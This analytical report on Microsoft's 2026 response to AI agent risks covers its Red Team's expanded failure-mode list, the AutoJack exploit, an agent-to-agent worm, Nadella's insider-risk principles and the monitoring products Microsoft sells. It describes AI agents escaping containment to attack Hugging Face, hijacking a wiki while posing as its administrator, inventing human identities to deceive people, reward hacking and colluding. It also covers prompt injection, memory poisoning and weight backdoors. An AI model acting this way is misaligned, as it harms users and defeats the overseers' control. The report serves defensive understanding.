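On 4 June 2026 the Red Team published version 2.0 of its list of failure modes. The first version relied largely on expert judgement, while the second draws on twelve months of attacks on deployed agents. Microsoft's reasons for the update included this new evidence and three changes in the agents people were using.

Open-source agent software had spread faster than security teams could handle. OpenClaw came out in January 2026 and gathered more than 336,000 stars, or bookmarks, on GitHub. An audit soon after the launch found 512 vulnerabilities. In the first week, more than 1,800 installations were leaking access keys and other credentials, and OpenClaw's marketplace contained 336 malicious plugins.

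MCP had become the usual way to connect models to tools, as Microsoft had hoped at Build. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities gained 99 entries for MCP-related software in 2025. Tool poisoning, one of the risks David Weston had named that May, was now a practical danger. Computer-use agents, which look at a screen and click as a person would, had also moved from research into everyday products such as Copilot Actions.

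The new version adds seven failure modes:

- Agentic supply chain compromise: a plugin, tool or prompt template from an outside supplier contains instructions that change how the agent behaves, with no malicious code involved.
- Goal hijacking: instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent to a different goal, although the attacker hasn't fully taken it over.
- Inter-agent trust escalation: a compromised agent claims an identity or permissions that it doesn't have, and the agent coordinating the work accepts the claim.
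- Visual attacks on computer-use agents: an image or screen that looks harmless to a person contains instructions that the agent follows.
- Session context contamination: information that an attacker introduces early in a long task distorts the agent's later decisions, although no single step looks wrong.
- MCP and plugin abuse: a malicious server exploits the trust built into the protocol, for example by changing how an agent uses other, trustworthy servers.
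- Capability disclosure: the agent reveals details of its tools, instructions or approval rules, which help an attacker plan the next step.

Some of these extend older entries. The 2025 list already included compromised tools, for instance, but the Red Team wrote it before MCP became standard.

Cross-prompt injection was the most reliable way into the systems the team attacked. The team often combined it with memory poisoning, as it had in its 2025 email experiment, but this time the targets were deployed agents. Human approval steps often failed to stop the attacks. In several tests, an outside input led to a serious result, such as data exfiltration, without any human action after the agent started work.

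This is better evidence than the first version had, but it is still hard to estimate risk from it. Microsoft reports that injection and memory poisoning occurred at "high frequency", but its announcement gives no counts and doesn't identify the systems. Microsoft also doesn't specify there which of the 2025 predictions were wrong, which would help anyone who had planned defences around them. A red team's success rate measures what skilled attackers can do when they try, so customers could suffer such attacks much less often.

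The recommendations are more specific than before. Fixed rules should determine when an agent must ask for approval, and the request should describe the actions the software is about to take, without relying on the agent's own account. Actions that are hard to undo should need stricter approval. When Microsoft launched Copilot Actions, it left open whether fixed rules would determine when an agent must ask.

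### AutoJack and risks between agents

About two weeks later, an example emerged in Microsoft's own AutoGen, a framework of ready-made code that programmers use to build agents. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Microsoft warns AI agents are being 'AutoJack'-ed by browsing untrusted websites*, reported that an attacker could combine three minor vulnerabilities to make an agent run the attacker's code when it visited a hostile website. Microsoft fixed the problem, and Fadilpašić reported that it did so in time.

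Weston had warned in May 2025 that connecting agents to tools could lead to this outcome, remote code execution. Each of the three vulnerabilities behind AutoJack was minor, so a company checking an agent for flaws might have left them all for later if it ranked them one at a time.

Other risks appear only when agents interact. Microsoft found four of them when it tested a live internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, used forums, private messages and shared tasks. In one, a malicious message spread from agent to agent like a computer worm and collected private data along the way. In another, an attacker used a trusted agent's reputation to introduce a false claim, and other agents joined in until the claim had convincing but fabricated evidence behind it.

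The 2025 list predicted that its new kinds of security failure would occur mainly in systems with several agents. This test supports that general prediction, which matters for the teams of agents that Microsoft had been promoting since Build. However, the test used Microsoft's own platform, and agents that only pass a sales proposal along a fixed sequence have fewer ways to influence one another than the tested agents did.

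### From hijacked agents to untrustworthy models

Microsoft's 2025 Windows warning was about agents that an outsider had hijacked. In February 2026 the company described a broader problem in its Cyber Pulse briefing. SecurityBrief UK reported that the briefing called agents that act against an organisation's interests "double agents", with possible causes including excessive permissions, flawed instructions and manipulation. It also cited a Microsoft-commissioned survey that found 29% of employees had used AI agents at work without approval. The respondents were more than 1,700 data security professionals, so the figure may not reflect what other staff do.

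Satya Nadella went further on 10 October, arguing in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026) that companies should treat the most advanced models as they treat employees with access to important systems. Companies give such employees identities, limit their privileges and log what they do, because even honest employees can make mistakes or have their accounts taken over by an attacker. Nadella wanted the same controls for models because nobody can yet trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or weights, the numbers that training adjusts. He wanted companies to keep "the supply of intelligence" apart from "the authority over it".

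In practice this means that software outside the model should decide what it can reach and do. Nadella set out seven principles:

- No important outcome should depend on a single model, and no model should check its own work.
- Every meaningful action should leave a record that people can read and the model can't alter.
- Companies should test the whole system continuously, including how it behaves under attack.
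- Each organisation should decide for itself what a model may access.
- Audits should be independent of the model under review.
- An authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task.
- When a system fails, the people affected should hear about it promptly.

Nine days later Hayete Gallot, who runs Microsoft's security business, announced new products and said that "frontier models, regardless of their origin, cannot be trusted". Frontier models are the most capable ones available. TechCrunch reported her statement the same day, along with Nadella's line about supply and authority. According to KIberblick's *Microsoft* (2026), Gallot stressed that the models aren't malicious. Developers train them to achieve goals, which can lead to reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. The models also lack information about a particular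 company's rules.

Windows Central's *Microsoft warns AI agents "can't be trusted" despite investing billions* quoted her as adding that agents may behave in unintended ways and collude with other agents "without needing to be compromised". This is the main difference from the 2025 warning. An agent that sorts Maria's downloads might be a danger even if every PDF in the folder is harmless.

Microsoft's Red Team had already included failures without an attacker in its first list, such as the agent that emptied its own database. But those were hypothetical examples in a technical paper, while Gallot was giving customers a reason to change how they run every agent.

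By then, real incidents had occurred. Windows Central connected her remarks with an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, by about 700 OpenAI agents that had escaped their containment and shared attack methods. Moody (2026) described two more cases in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*. In one, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while solving tasks, at times posing as its administrator. In the other, agents in a security test by Britain's AI Security Institute invented human identities and used them to deceive people.

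Moody objected to the word "rogue", which he thought made the agents sound human and obscured more important issues. The word "insider" has some of the same problem, since an employee who breaks the rules usually knows them. Still, Nadella's argument assumes only that agents can do harm and that nobody can reliably predict when they will, not that they have human motives.

The wider warning also changes which defences are useful. Filters for cross-prompt injection detect instructions from outsiders, so they can't catch an agent that takes a harmful shortcut on its own. Limits on what the agent can access still work, whatever causes the bad behaviour.

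In November, Microsoft Research raised a third possibility, that someone might tamper with a model before a company uses it. *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (Kobie, 2026) reported that small changes to a model's weights could create a backdoor, a hidden way for an attacker to control its behaviour. Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique.

### The controls Microsoft announced

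Gallot's announcement came with controls at very different stages of readiness. The table below combines KIberblick's 20 October summary with Microsoft's November announcements.

| Control | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Local agent discovery | Finds agents running on employees' computers and the MCP servers they use | Available on Windows, in preview on Macs |
| Runtime protection | Checks local agents' prompts and tool use for injection, and can block an action | In preview on Windows |
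| Dynamic Agent Risk | Gives each agent a risk score and keeps it up to date | Announced in October, in preview from November |
| Dynamic Permissions | Gives an agent only the access one task needs, for as long as the task lasts | Announced in October without a date |
| Guardian Agents | Use AI agents to investigate and contain other agents | Announced in October without a date |

Riley (2026), in *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents*, explained how the parts would fit together. If a company's expense-claims agent started opening personnel files, its risk score would rise because its behaviour no longer matched what the company intended. The system might first stop it from changing anything, then hold its more consequential actions until a person approves them, and finally isolate it or shut it down. The first step would protect the files from deletion,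 but the agent could still read them, which could lead to a leak.

Dynamic Permissions would address the problem more directly, since an agent with access only to expense claims couldn't open the personnel files. Microsoft had set this standard for agents on Windows in October 2025. A year later, it had announced a product that met the standard but had given no release date.

Guardian Agents are harder to reconcile with Nadella's essay. He supported using models to test one another, but warned that this could produce "an opaque model inside an opaque orchestration layer, watched by another opaque model". Guardian Agents can act on their own to contain an agent, although people set the policies and approval rules. If a guardian misjudges a situation, the company will need a record of what happened that is independent of the guardian.

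### Windows at the end of 2026

Microsoft made more of this available in November at Ignite, its conference for business customers. ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026), which summarises a Dark Reading report, describes how IT staff could find 60 types of agent on Windows computers, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot, and restrict any they hadn't approved. Approved agents could run in Microsoft Execution Containers, which are sandboxes that limit what a program can reach. Riley reported that the monitoring sits outside the container, so a compromised agent can't switch it off.

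This follows Nadella's principle of keeping controls away from the model, and goes beyond the 2025 agent workspace by covering other companies' agents. A container's security still depends on the software around it having no serious flaws. Microsoft executives said at Ignite that AI models were getting better at finding and exploiting such flaws. The company's monthly security update fixed more than 1,000 of them in November, up from fewer than 100 in March.

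The new tools are for organisations whose IT staff manage their computers, so they would do little for Maria at home. It is also unclear whether Copilot Actions and the agent workspace had left preview. ThreatRoundup lists several Windows security features that became generally available or entered preview at Ignite, but not these two.

### The sales case at Ignite

Nadella opened Ignite by presenting Copilot as the "new OS for work". In *Microsoft wants to make Copilot the 'new OS for work'*, Kelly (2026) took this to mean that Copilot would change from an assistant into the layer on which all office work takes place. Word, Excel and PowerPoint became available inside Copilot. Nadella said that people would remain at the centre.

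The same conference also covered the dangers of agents. Microsoft's *Plan your Ignite agenda* (2026) invited customers to sessions on securing "agentic insiders", and its examples of what agents do, such as writing code and processing expenses, could equally have been used to sell them.

Microsoft (2026) reported that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, a service launched in May 2026 that helps companies keep track of their agents. Like the adoption figures at Build, this number doesn't measure whether the agents do useful work. When a company connects a platform such as Amazon Bedrock or Salesforce, Agent 365 automatically registers that platform's agents, so the total may include many agents that aren't Microsoft's or that nobody uses regularly. It does suggest that companies now commonly have trouble knowing which agents exist, as Microsoft did in its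 own offices in 2025.

Microsoft also acknowledged in the announcement that customers were asking what the agents cost and whether they were worth it. It responded with another feature, still in preview, that tracks usage and spending.

Nadella continued to make both arguments. *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026) reports that he told a bank's audience in Sydney in November to treat "some of these models as insider risk". "Some" is a little softer than Gallot's "regardless of their origin". On 6 December, in *The Two Frontiers of Intelligence*, Nadella (2026) referred to a "current lack of technical and scientific understanding" of how to keep increasingly capable models safe. He welcomed the debate about it, then turned to his main subject, how businesses can get the most economic value from AI.

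### Selling the monitoring

The day after Gallot's announcement, Mark Neely, a consultant in Sydney, objected in *Microsoft warns customers not to trust the AI it sells* (2026) that "Microsoft sells the watcher" and profits, through its monitoring products, from the fear that its warning creates. Microsoft's pages support the point. Abdo (2026), in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*, introduced the October controls as new capabilities of Project Perception, Microsoft's AI security system, and of Microsoft 365 E7. The E7 suite contains both Copilot and Agent 365, so a customer can buy the agents and the tools to monitor them in one package.

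Neely also offered a reply to his own objection. Companies rarely criticise products in which they have invested billions unless they believe the criticism, and Microsoft has large investments in both OpenAI and Anthropic. (He gave the warning less weight because he thought Nadella's essay was private. In fact Nadella had published it on his own website and, as Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, reported, on X.)

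The reply is somewhat persuasive, but the admission probably hurts Microsoft less than it seems to. If customers decide that no model can be trusted, software that controls models becomes more valuable, and Microsoft is well placed to sell it. A customer who believes Gallot may well keep using Copilot and also buy software to monitor it.

Other evidence supports the warning, whatever Microsoft's motives. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which doesn't sell agents, reached a similar conclusion about prompt injection in 2025, and the AI Security Institute reported misconduct by its own agents. The Red Team also published its first list a year before Agent 365 went on sale.

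Microsoft's commercial interest matters more in the remedies it recommends. For some tasks the cheapest protection is to give an agent much less access, or not to use one, and a company that sells both agents and monitoring has little reason to recommend this. Nadella wrote that no single model should control both a system's behaviour and the evidence needed to judge it. A customer could reasonably apply the same test of independence to a supplier that provides the assistant, the operating system and the logs.

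Neely advised asking who can stop an agent, and whether that person answers to the customer or to the supplier. Microsoft's controls leave policy with the customer, which partly addresses this. At Ignite the company also announced an AI Transparency Initiative, in which it and more than 40 organisations, including Mastercard and Volvo Cars, plan to write open standards for checking what AI systems do. Such standards could let outsiders check Microsoft's agents without relying on Microsoft's tools, but the group has not yet produced them.
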